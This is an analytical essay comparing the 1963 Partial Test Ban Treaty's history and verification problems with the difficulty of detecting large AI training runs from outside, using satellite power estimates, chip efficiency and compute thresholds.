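# Does the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty model a ban on detectable frontier training runs?

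## 1955 to 1963: how a full test ban became a partial one

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 (PTBT, or Limited Test Ban Treaty) prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It leaves underground tests legal because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the inspections that Washington thought an underground ban would need. Could the same bargain work for artificial intelligence, banning only training runs (the computations that produce AI models) large enough for other states to detect without entering a data centre?

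### Fallout and the demand for a ban

A nuclear test is an explosion that a state sets off to learn whether a weapon design works, and sometimes to show others that it does. A state might trust a simple fission bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the Hiroshima bomb, but not a compact thermonuclear warhead. Daryl Kimball argues in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* that a country cannot confidently develop more advanced designs without explosive tests. A ban on testing was therefore attractive as a way to slow the arms race.

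Most of the public wanted a ban for a different reason. They feared fallout, the radioactive debris that an explosion throws up and the wind carries off. In 1954 the American test Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, exploded with the force of 15 megatons of TNT, more than twice what its designers expected. Its fallout spread over more than 11,000 square kilometres, reached inhabited atolls and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Within weeks the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Fallout also contained strontium-90, a product of nuclear fission that the body absorbs much as it does calcium. It passed from pasture into milk and from milk into children's bones, and an American survey of baby teeth documented the build-up. Support for a ban among the US public rose from 20 percent in 1954 to 63 percent in 1957.

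These two motives require different treaties, because a state that moves its tests deep underground stops almost all of the fallout but can keep improving its weapons.

### How outsiders detected a test

Verification means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement. For a test ban, the evidence depended on where the explosion took place.

An explosion in the air sent out a pressure wave, which sensitive barometers picked up at long range as very low-frequency sound. It also left debris, which aircraft could collect on filters far from the test site, outside the tester's borders. Chemists could then identify a mixture of isotopes that no volcano or meteor produces, and find clues to the bomb's design. Under water the main signal was sound, which travels so well in the sea that underwater microphones and island seismometers can record a distant blast. An underwater blast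 also contaminates the water around it.

Tests in space were harder to detect, and space was the one environment where the ban came slightly before the instruments to monitor it. There is no air to carry a pressure wave and no debris to collect, so monitoring requires satellites that can detect the burst of X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons. Scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 thought detecting tests in space was impractical. The United States launched its first Vela satellites, built for the job, only in October 1963, the month the treaty entered into force.

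When a nuclear test takes place deep underground, the rock contains the debris, the flash and most of the blast, as the United States showed in September 1957 with Rainier, its first fully contained underground shot. Little escapes except seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. A distant seismometer might well register a test without identifying it as one. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a background paper from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), says negotiators failed to agree on a full ban in 1963 because, in the American view, seismic signals alone could not show whether a significant number of underground events were earthquakes or explosions.

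Outsiders detected many underground tests, so calling them "undetectable" is a little inaccurate. In July 1962 the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, stressed this to the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, telling him that the United States had detected and publicised an unannounced Soviet underground test from outside the Soviet Union. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* contains Thompson's report. Khrushchev was right about that test, but one detection is little evidence of how many smaller explosions might pass for earthquakes.

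The American remedy was on-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to the place where the suspicious tremor began.

### From a full ban to a deadlock

The Soviet Union proposed a test ban at the United Nations in May 1955, as part of a general disarmament plan, and the United States rejected it because it lacked wider controls. Serious work began in the summer of 1958, when experts from eight countries met in Geneva to study whether a ban could be policed. They designed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and ten at sea. They estimated it would detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons, and tests in the air down to 1 kiloton. They did not settle who would staff the posts or when inspectors could visit a suspicious site. That October the three nuclear powers, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, began to negotiate a comprehensive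 ban and stopped testing while they talked.

The technical optimism lasted a few months. Data from American underground tests in 1958 persuaded US scientists that the network would work only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, and Soviet negotiators suspected a ruse. Analysts at the Livermore weapons laboratory and the RAND Corporation then examined cavity decoupling, in which a tester muffles a bomb's seismic signal by setting it off inside a large enough underground cavity. They calculated that this could make a 300-kiloton explosion look like a one-kiloton one. Another American panel warned that even inspectors on the spot would have serious difficulty establishing that a test had taken place.

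Decoupling was a real physical effect, but how far a cheat could exploit it depended on geology, construction and the other traces left by digging a huge hole. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay that draws warnings from the episode for AI agreements, describes how opponents of a full ban made the assumptions most favourable to the cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as grounds for rejecting the ban. By 1963, Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had lost patience with this. In his *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16*, he complained that whenever a solution came near, somebody found a new scientific theory, and he gave the "big hole" as his example.

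In April 1959 President Eisenhower offered to ban atmospheric tests first and leave the rest for later. Khrushchev called this a "dishonest deal", and the White House replied that it still wanted a complete ban. In February 1960 the Americans proposed banning every test that the Geneva network could verify, including underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, with roughly twenty inspections a year. The limits of the instruments set this threshold, which is closer in form to a compute threshold (a rule that applies to training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations) than anything in the final treaty. The Soviet Union accepted most of the proposal, provided that all sides also suspended smaller tests for four or five years. Then, in May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the talks deteriorated. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that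 it would resume testing, and on 30 October it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever.

By August 1962 the United States and Britain had drafted a comprehensive treaty with inspections and a partial treaty without them. The Soviet Union accepted neither. In a letter that September, Khrushchev (1962) insisted that "national means" were adequate for detecting underground tests, but showed interest in unmanned seismic stations, the "black boxes" that scientists had recently discussed in London. Kennedy replied in his *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that such stations would help but would still leave the cause of some events in doubt.

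### Three inspections or seven

After the Cuban missile crisis the gap narrowed quickly. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted the principle of inspection and offered two or three visits a year. He seems to have thought this would secure a deal, because he understood that the American negotiator Arthur Dean would accept two to four. Dean denied it. Kennedy (1963) explained in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, already a cut from the earlier demand for twelve to twenty. Khrushchev replied that he thought inspection generally unnecessary and had offered the quota only to reach an agreement. By February the United States had come down to seven, while the Soviet Union stayed at three.

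In his March letter to Kennedy, Macmillan set out how much the extra four inspections would improve the odds of catching a hidden test. If instruments left about twenty-five Soviet events a year unexplained and one of them was a hidden test, seven inspections would have roughly a one in four chance of finding it, five would have one in five, and three about one in nine. The chance is the quota divided by the number of events. Macmillan added that a series of tests would be easier to catch. Extending his reasoning to three hidden tests among the twenty-five events gives randomly chosen inspections about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one under a quota of seven, and about 33 percent under a quota of three. All these figures assume that inspectors who reach the right spot recognise what they find.

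The difference was therefore real, but no number in the range offered certainty. Macmillan thought cheating would be very risky for Moscow anyway, because exposure would be humiliating and would lose it a possible agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, which it wanted because of Germany. The two governments also understood the number differently. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, an American negotiator recalled telling the Soviet deputy foreign minister that the number of inspections had to bear a reasonable scientific relationship to the number of unidentified events. Khrushchev saw the number as a political concession. Daley treats both figures as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. That seems right, because seismology could supply the twenty-five but could not determine what odds were acceptable.

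The number of inspections was not the only obstacle. Khrushchev had implied that inspectors should visit only earthquake zones, but Kennedy thought tremors were most suspicious in places that seldom had earthquakes. They also disagreed about where to put the black boxes. In a joint letter to Khrushchev in April 1963, preserved in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), Kennedy and Macmillan admitted that the two sides were stuck on what to settle first. Moscow wanted to fix the quota before the procedures, while the West would not fix a quota until it knew what an inspection would consist of.

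Washington feared that a series of secret tests would teach Soviet designers something important while American laboratories kept to the rules, and Moscow feared espionage. *Nuclear Test Ban Appeal*, an April 1962 Reuters report in Papers Past, describes Khrushchev treating Western demands for control as demands to let NATO spies onto Soviet soil. Ambassador Thompson wrote that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but that it was probably more important to him to conceal how weak he was. If Thompson was right, no promise of good behaviour by inspectors would have been enough, because even an honest inspector could see too much. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable security precautions while inspectors travelled to a site, but the offer did not help.

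Khrushchev ended the argument in Moscow on 15 July 1963 by telling the American envoy Averell Harriman and the British envoy Lord Hailsham that he would not now accept even one inspection. His reason, which Harriman recorded in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, was that a cat may promise to eat only the mice but will take the bacon when nobody is in the room. When Harriman suggested keeping somebody in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

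A ban in three environments needed no inspection, and Khrushchev had changed his position and was ready to sign one. Many in the Soviet weapons industry disliked a partial ban because the United States had far more experience testing underground, with 89 such tests by 1962 against two Soviet ones. But Soviet nuclear scientists warned about the health effects of fallout, and Khrushchev wanted calmer relations after the Cuban missile crisis. By Harriman's account, he said that both sides had already tested enough to go on building weapons, that the arms race would continue, and that the ban would merely satisfy the public that contamination of the atmosphere had stopped, which he thought was a big thing in itself. Harriman hoped the ban would do more, because Washington believed that no country could acquire a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere.

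### What the treaty contains

The three governments signed on 5 August 1963, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October. *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and under Water* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1964) has five short articles. In Article I, each party undertakes "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, at any place under its jurisdiction or control. The article's second paragraph forbids each party to help anyone else carry one out.

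The treaty prohibits "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests. The Americans had come to Moscow with a draft that allowed peaceful explosions, such as blasting for excavation, but they accepted a wider ban because of the limits of outside observation. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* quotes George Ball, the acting secretary of state, explaining to Kennedy that without additional controls it was too difficult to tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test.

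Article I also prohibits explosions in any other environment, including underground, if they cause "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits of the State" that conducts them. The legality of an underground test therefore depends on whether its debris crosses a border, not on the size of the bomb. This fits the preamble, in which the parties declare their wish to end the contamination of the environment. It also suits the available instruments, because a neighbouring state can sample the debris on its own territory. The clause leaves room for a later treaty against all underground tests. In the meantime, as the National Security Archive puts it, the partial ban made them routine.

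The other four articles cover amendments, ratification, withdrawal and the official languages. None provides for verification, and the treaty has no inspectorate, data exchange or complaints procedure. By contrast, the comprehensive treaty of 1996, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sets up an organisation with its own monitoring system and a process for on-site inspections. A party to the PTBT that suspects cheating can protest, or withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

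Each government was to watch the others with its own aircraft, microphones, seismometers and, before long, satellites. Diplomats now call these national technical means, a phrase that entered treaties only with the US-Soviet arms agreements of 1972. Khrushchev spoke of "national means" ten years earlier, and the PTBT relied on the practice without naming it. In the 1972 agreements, each side also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them, protections that the PTBT lacks.

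## 1963 to 2026: what the partial ban achieved and what it left open

The PTBT ended most fallout and did little to slow the arms race.

### Fallout fell and testing continued

The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, estimates in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000) that the average person's annual dose from atmospheric tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and was below 0.006 in the 1990s. Natural radiation gives people about 2.4 millisieverts a year, so the average dose from tests was never large. People downwind received far higher doses. On Rongelap, an atoll in the path of Castle Bravo's fallout, the average external dose was 1,900 millisieverts.

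Any long pause in testing would have lowered the radiation dose, because debris in the upper atmosphere eventually settles and decays. The voluntary moratorium of 1958 had collapsed within three years, but the treaty made the pause last, and the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and Britain have conducted no acknowledged atmospheric test since 1963.

They kept testing underground. Vitaly Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* lists the known explosions by year, and its figures add up as follows.

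| Period | US, atmospheric | US, underground | Soviet, atmospheric | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1962 | 213 | 89 | 219 | 2 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964–1992 | 0 | 683 | 0 | 494 |

The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests, and the first American figure includes the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. American testing rose from about 17 explosions a year before 1963 to about 24 a year after. The Soviet average rose too, from about 16 a year to 18, counting from the first Soviet test to the last. Counting all countries, about seven in ten of the nuclear explosions on Fedchenko's list came after 1963.

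The treaty was only part of the reason testing moved underground. The United States had already conducted 57 of its 96 tests underground in 1962. The Soviet Union conducted 78 of its 79 tests in the atmosphere that year, so it had to change much more.

Weapon designers could still learn what they needed by testing underground. Engineers drilled a hole a few hundred metres deep, or up to a kilometre for a large device, lowered the bomb and its instruments, and refilled the shaft. The instruments sent their readings up cables in the microseconds before the explosion destroyed them. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, the overwhelming majority of tests were done to develop weapons or study their effects.

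Testing underground did limit the size of explosions. UNSCEAR attributes 440 megatons to 543 atmospheric tests and only 90 megatons to 1,876 underground ones, or roughly 810 kilotons per atmospheric test and 48 per underground test. (UNSCEAR's totals are higher than Fedchenko's because it includes safety tests and counts each charge separately when a state fired several together.) Nobody could repeat the Soviet 50-megaton test underground. But the United States exploded a device of up to 5 megatons beneath an Alaskan island in 1971, and the B61, a thermonuclear bomb in today's American arsenal, reportedly yields no more than about 300 kilotons. States could therefore still test most useful warhead designs underground.

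### The promise that won over the Senate

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and many senators worried that this one would let American weapons fall behind. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, supported it on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards. The government had to run an aggressive programme of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric testing, and improve its ability to detect foreign tests. Kennedy gave Senate leaders written assurances on these points, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963.

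The government kept the first promise, conducting 45 underground tests in 1964, 48 in 1966 and 56 in 1968. To get the treaty ratified, Kennedy had committed his government to extensive underground testing, the only kind still legal. The laboratories and the military could then cite his pledge against any later proposal for a full ban.

### Countries that stayed out, and countries that tested underground from the start

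France and China refused to sign the treaty. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, a year after the treaty entered into force, and had conducted 23 atmospheric tests by 1980. France conducted 46 in the South Pacific between 1966 and 1974. *Nuclear Explosions 1945-1998* (Bergkvist and Ferm, 2000) describes the French move underground after 1974 as a concession to international criticism. The treaty may have helped make atmospheric testing disreputable even for countries it did not bind, though France had its own reasons to care about opinion in the Pacific, and China kept testing in the atmosphere for six more years.

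The United States had hoped that the ban would also keep new countries from getting the bomb, but it did not. India, a party to the treaty, conducted its first nuclear explosion underground in 1974, as did Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The first five nuclear powers had started with atmospheric tests, which the treaty banned, but it still allowed underground ones.

### Leaks across borders and a flash over the ocean

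Underground tests sometimes leaked, or "vented", radioactive gas and dust through cracks or a badly sealed shaft. UNSCEAR cites 32 underground tests in Nevada that contaminated land outside the test site. Venting broke the treaty only if the debris crossed a border, and some did. Between 1966 and 1990 Sweden's defence research establishment detected leaks from six Soviet and two American underground tests, and Bergkvist and Ferm class all eight as violations. Sweden was only one monitoring country and far from Nevada, so the true number of violations was probably higher.

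The two governments mostly kept quiet about venting. A State Department document, published by the National Security Archive in 2013 and reported by Beyond Nuclear (2013), describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". Both sides had leaks to hide, and neither wanted a public quarrel over a treaty it valued. In March 1987, however, the State Department publicly accused Moscow of a violation after instruments outside Soviet territory picked up debris from a test on 25 February (NZPA-Reuter, *Soviet N-test attacked*, 1987). It would not reveal where the debris was detected or how much there was, because those details would expose its intelligence-collection methods. A government that relies on national technical means can often convince itself of a violation without being able to show others the evidence.

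The most serious suspected violation was in the atmosphere, where detection was supposed to be easy. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash, the usual signature of an atmospheric nuclear explosion, over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel of scientists thought it was probably not a nuclear test. The Arms Control Association cites strong evidence from independent experts that it was, likely an Israeli test with South African cooperation, but no government or international body has officially determined this. Both countries had joined the PTBT, but the treaty has no body that could investigate, so nobody was obliged to settle the question.

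### The 1974 treaty: a limit on size

The superpowers first agreed to limit the size of underground weapon tests in July 1974. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and a companion treaty in 1976 dealt with peaceful explosions. The 150-kiloton limit took effect by mutual restraint at the end of March 1976. It did little to reduce the number of tests. The two countries together averaged about 45 a year from 1971 to 1975 and about 42 from 1977 to 1984.

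A limit on size made verification harder in one respect. Observers now had to measure an explosion as well as detect it, and they had to infer its yield from the ground motion that seismometers recorded. The same bomb shakes dense, wet rock and dry, porous rock differently, so the estimate depends on the type of rock. As late as 2017, published estimates of North Korea's largest test ran from 50 kilotons to a megaton.

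The treaty's protocol therefore required each side to confine tests to declared sites, describe their geology, and give the true yields of some explosions so the other side could calibrate its instruments. The two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. But they were to exchange the data only after the treaty took effect, and the dispute over Soviet yields kept the treaty from being ratified. Michael Krepon, in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, recalls that the treaty was stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

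The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presents the case of those who accused the Soviet Union of cheating. In its account, American officials revised their formula for estimating Soviet yields, which halved the estimates. Within a year, the Soviet Union nearly doubled the size of its tests and again appeared to exceed the limit. The paper is advocacy from a conservative think tank, but if a revised formula could halve the estimates, seismic data alone could not settle whether the Soviet Union was cheating.

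On-site measurement broke the deadlock over verifying the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists bring instruments to one of its tests. A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to measure the other's larger tests on site. The Soviet Union had thus accepted foreign technicians at its test sites 27 years after Khrushchev refused even one inspection. When the treaty entered into force in December 1990, the Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union had already conducted its last test.

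### The 1996 treaty: a complete ban that is not in force

President Carter tried and failed to secure a full ban in the late 1970s. According to a National Academies history, the Reagan administration kept a full ban as a long-term goal but judged it contrary to American security interests at the time. Testing stopped before diplomats finished a treaty. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992, and France and China stopped in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in September of that year.

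The CTBT bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Unlike both earlier treaties, it prohibits explosions too small for instruments to detect from a distance. It provides for enforcement through a worldwide network of seismometers, sound sensors and air samplers, and through on-site inspections covering up to 1,000 square kilometres. In February 2026 the treaty's organisation in Vienna had 307 certified facilities in the network, out of a planned 337 (CTBTO, 2026).

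The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Seismic waves can show that an explosion happened without showing that it was nuclear, so analysts also look for radioactive xenon seeping out of the rock. They found it after the tests of 2006 and 2013, but reported none after the 2009 test or the two in 2016, and the traces in 2017 were ambiguous. Nobody doubted that these explosions were nuclear, because North Korea announced its tests.

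Inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can begin only when it enters into force, which requires ratification by all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear facilities. Nine of those ratifications are still missing. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported in September that a 179th state had ratified, but this did not change the treaty's status. Meanwhile, the halt in testing depends on voluntary moratoria. In *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, Rusten (2026) judges that the risk of a return to explosive testing is higher than it has been in decades.

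### First step or substitute

Blaming the PTBT for the lack of a full ban in 1963 would be unfair, because after the deadlock over inspections the practical alternative was probably no treaty at all. The treaty's text also left room for a wider ban, and governments returned to the subject in 1974 and 1996.

A complete ban took another 33 years, and by then the end of the Cold War had done more than any treaty to stop testing. Once fallout declined, the remaining argument for a full ban concerned warhead development, which did not contaminate milk as fallout had. The agreement to keep quiet about leaks also spared both governments further protest. France repeated the pattern on a smaller scale. It moved its testing underground under pressure over its atmospheric tests, then conducted another 147 tests before stopping in 1996.

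The National Security Archive calls the treaty a public health success that nevertheless made it easier for the superpowers to develop nuclear arms, which seems fair. For about a generation, the partial ban took the place of a full one, because it removed the most popular reason for a full ban while the safeguards strengthened the people who wanted to stop at a partial one.

### Two tremors near Lop Nur

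On 6 February 2026 a US under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, the muffling technique that troubled the negotiators around 1960. China's foreign ministry called the allegations "outright lies". The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged 2020 test.

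Eleven days later, after another American official had cited a seismic reading from Kazakhstan, Floyd added that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, in the region of China's Lop Nur test site. Rusten places them more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield according to an earlier CTBTO (2026) statement. Both events were far below that level, and Floyd said the data alone were not enough to determine their cause with confidence.

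His statement is consistent with both governments' accounts. Small earthquakes and mining blasts produce faint signals, and so would a larger explosion that had been muffled. Inspectors might have been able to resolve the matter, but neither government has ratified the treaty that would send them. The United States has since worked on both detection and access to sites. On 30 September it set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its detection of small nuclear ones, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that Washington was pressing Beijing to let each side visit the other's nuclear sites.

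## 2023 to 2026: what outsiders can see of a training run

A nuclear test can send debris, sound or seismic waves across a border, but a training run is a long computation inside a building, and little except waste heat gets out. Outside observers therefore look for the equipment a large run requires and have to infer the run from it.

### Chips, power and heat

Developers measure a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, xAI trained its model Grok 4 with about 5×10^26 FLOP, on computing power equal to roughly 100,000 H100s. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. A tablet computer would need about 400,000 years to do the same work. To finish within months, a developer has to run tens or hundreds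 of thousands of specialised chips together.

The chips must exchange data very quickly, so engineers pack them close together. One rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid carries it away from the chips, and large chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it into the air. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need about a gigawatt of electricity, as much as Seattle uses, and a few thousand construction workers for about two years. Epoch's primer concludes that a project on this scale is much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was.

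*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. Five don't require the suspected country's permission: satellite and aerial imagery, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The paper classes all five as national technical means, a broader use of the term than in arms control. It gives precedents and possible evasions for each method but does not measure how well they work. Researchers have since published estimates and error ranges for satellite imagery.

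### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group estimates a site's power. Analysts usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports or databases, then buy high-resolution images of it. They look for outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. They then count the cooling units and the fans on each, and measure the fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products uses these figures to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity computers use turns into heat, so this gives an estimate of the power available to them.

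At a Google site in Omaha, for example, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Where Epoch had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were 77 to 118 percent of it. That range slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because the analysts had adjusted the model using the same reference data. They expect about 80 percent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and equipment specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two.

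Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, so the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch's method gave a wide range for the capacity of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, 200 to 500 MW, against a published 300 MW. The Federation's analyst thinks images are better for checking claims about construction than for estimating capacity. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

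In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, also in Memphis, as the largest operating AI site, at about 946 MW. By early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic first, at 1,037 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first again, at 1,246 MW. These figures are for the power available for computing, which a site does not always use in full.

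Finding sites is harder than measuring them. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database often misses sites below about 100 MW, and it can miss some Amazon buildings that have no obvious cooling fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and its method works best for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW.

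Intelligence agencies have better satellites and take more pictures, so they can presumably find more than Epoch does. But most of the sites in Epoch's database are in the United States, where companies advertise their data centres and local governments often publish the permits. The coverage figure is therefore weak evidence of how many sites Epoch would find if governments were trying to hide them.

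### A data centre, AI chips or a training run?

An observer has to establish whether a site is a large data centre, whether it contains AI chips, and whether those chips are training a model or running a finished one to get answers (inference). An observer can usually tell from images whether a large site is a data centre, but images give only partial evidence about the chips and almost none about whether they are training a model.

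The evidence about chips comes mainly from cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with three zones, all but the northern one with the cooling capacity typical of AI work. Coloured streaks in the images show that some cooling fans are turning, and water vapour above the towers suggests that the buildings beneath them are in use. But computers that don't run AI produce heat too. DataCentreNews UK reported on a thermal satellite image from the company SatVu that shows which parts of a vast bitcoin mine are active and which are dormant.

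Epoch usually infers a site's chip type from the chips its owner has recently bought, because an image of a roof does not show what is underneath. By Epoch's figures, the Huawei chips at Horinger need about 2.1 kilowatts to match the computing power of one H100, while the newer Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 need about 0.85. An observer who measured a site's electricity use correctly but mistook one type for the other would misjudge its computing power by a factor of about 2.5. The owner's identity is sometimes uncertain too. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips at another Inner Mongolian site as "possibly" belonging to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

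Outsiders have even more difficulty establishing whether the chips are training a model, because most chips that run AI models can also train them. MIRI's *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development, makes this point about any state that claims to be doing only inference. Outsiders generally learn a site's purpose from what people say about it. VNET, the company that operates the Ulanqab campus, says that the campus handles training. TechNode (2026) reported in September, citing people familiar with the plans, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia for inference only. If DeepSeek later used those chips for training, the building might look exactly the same.

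Electricity use may help outsiders identify training, which tends to draw more power than inference. The load can also swing sharply within seconds as thousands of chips work and pause in step, but a satellite that photographs a site every few days cannot record these swings. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 conference paper, examines whether power readings can distinguish language-model training from other work. Its readings came from the hardware itself, in an experiment on a single chip. An outside observer would not have access to such readings and would have to assess a site with many chips.

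The test-ban negotiators could not rely on seismometers to distinguish every underground explosion from an earthquake, but an explosion at least produced a tremor. A data centre that switches from inference to training may produce no new signal that outsiders can detect.

### How large a run would have to be

To estimate how much power a run of a given size requires, suppose that an H100 performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP a second, about a fifth of its theoretical peak in 8-bit arithmetic, and accounts for 1.2 kilowatts of a site's power. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that a server with eight H100s drew at most 8.4 kilowatts during training, or 1.05 per chip. Adding the 14 percent that Epoch allows for other computing equipment gives the 1.2 kilowatts assumed above. Cooling would add roughly another 20 to 40 percent at peak.

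On these assumptions, 100,000 chips perform 4×10^19 FLOP a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a fifth the size of Grok 4's, takes them about 29 days at 120 MW. That power level is just above the point where Epoch's methods begin to work well.

A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in one proposed treaty, would take 5,000 chips about six days and draw 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart say that such a load is probably too small to help reveal a secret site. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 MW.

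A detection-limited ban, which covers only what states can detect without on-site inspection, would therefore need a high threshold. Suppose observers can find every site above 100 MW and none below it, and a developer will wait 100 days for a run to finish. A site just under 100 MW could then complete a run of almost 3×10^26 FLOP, more than half the size of Grok 4's. If observers could find every site above 50 MW, the largest such run would be half that size, still far above 10^24 FLOP. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, so even these thresholds may be too low.

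A training run of a given size also becomes harder for outsiders to detect over time, because better chips do the same computation with less power. The table shows how much power a 29-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires at the efficiency of different sites, assuming all the chips achieve the same share of their peak speed.

| Hardware | Power for 10^26 FLOP in 29 days |
|---|---|
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger | 210 MW |
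| H100s | 120 MW |
| Newer Nvidia chips, as at Colossus 2 | 84 MW |

On the chips at Colossus 2, the run would already need less than 100 MW. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. In Epoch AI's more recent *AI data centers* data, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for electrical power every ten, which implies about 1.4-fold growth a year in computing per watt at the largest sites. At either rate, the run that needs 120 MW on H100s would need only about 30 to 40 MW on chips three years newer. The parties to a treaty could raise its FLOP threshold every year or two, but that would legalise ever larger runs. If they kept the threshold where it was, more and more violations would fall below the level that observers can detect. Better algorithms add to the problem by reducing the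 FLOP needed for a given level of ability.

The table also shows that a Chinese run on Huawei chips would be easier to detect than an American run of the same size. The 1963 treaty was similarly uneven, because it favoured the side with more experience of underground testing.

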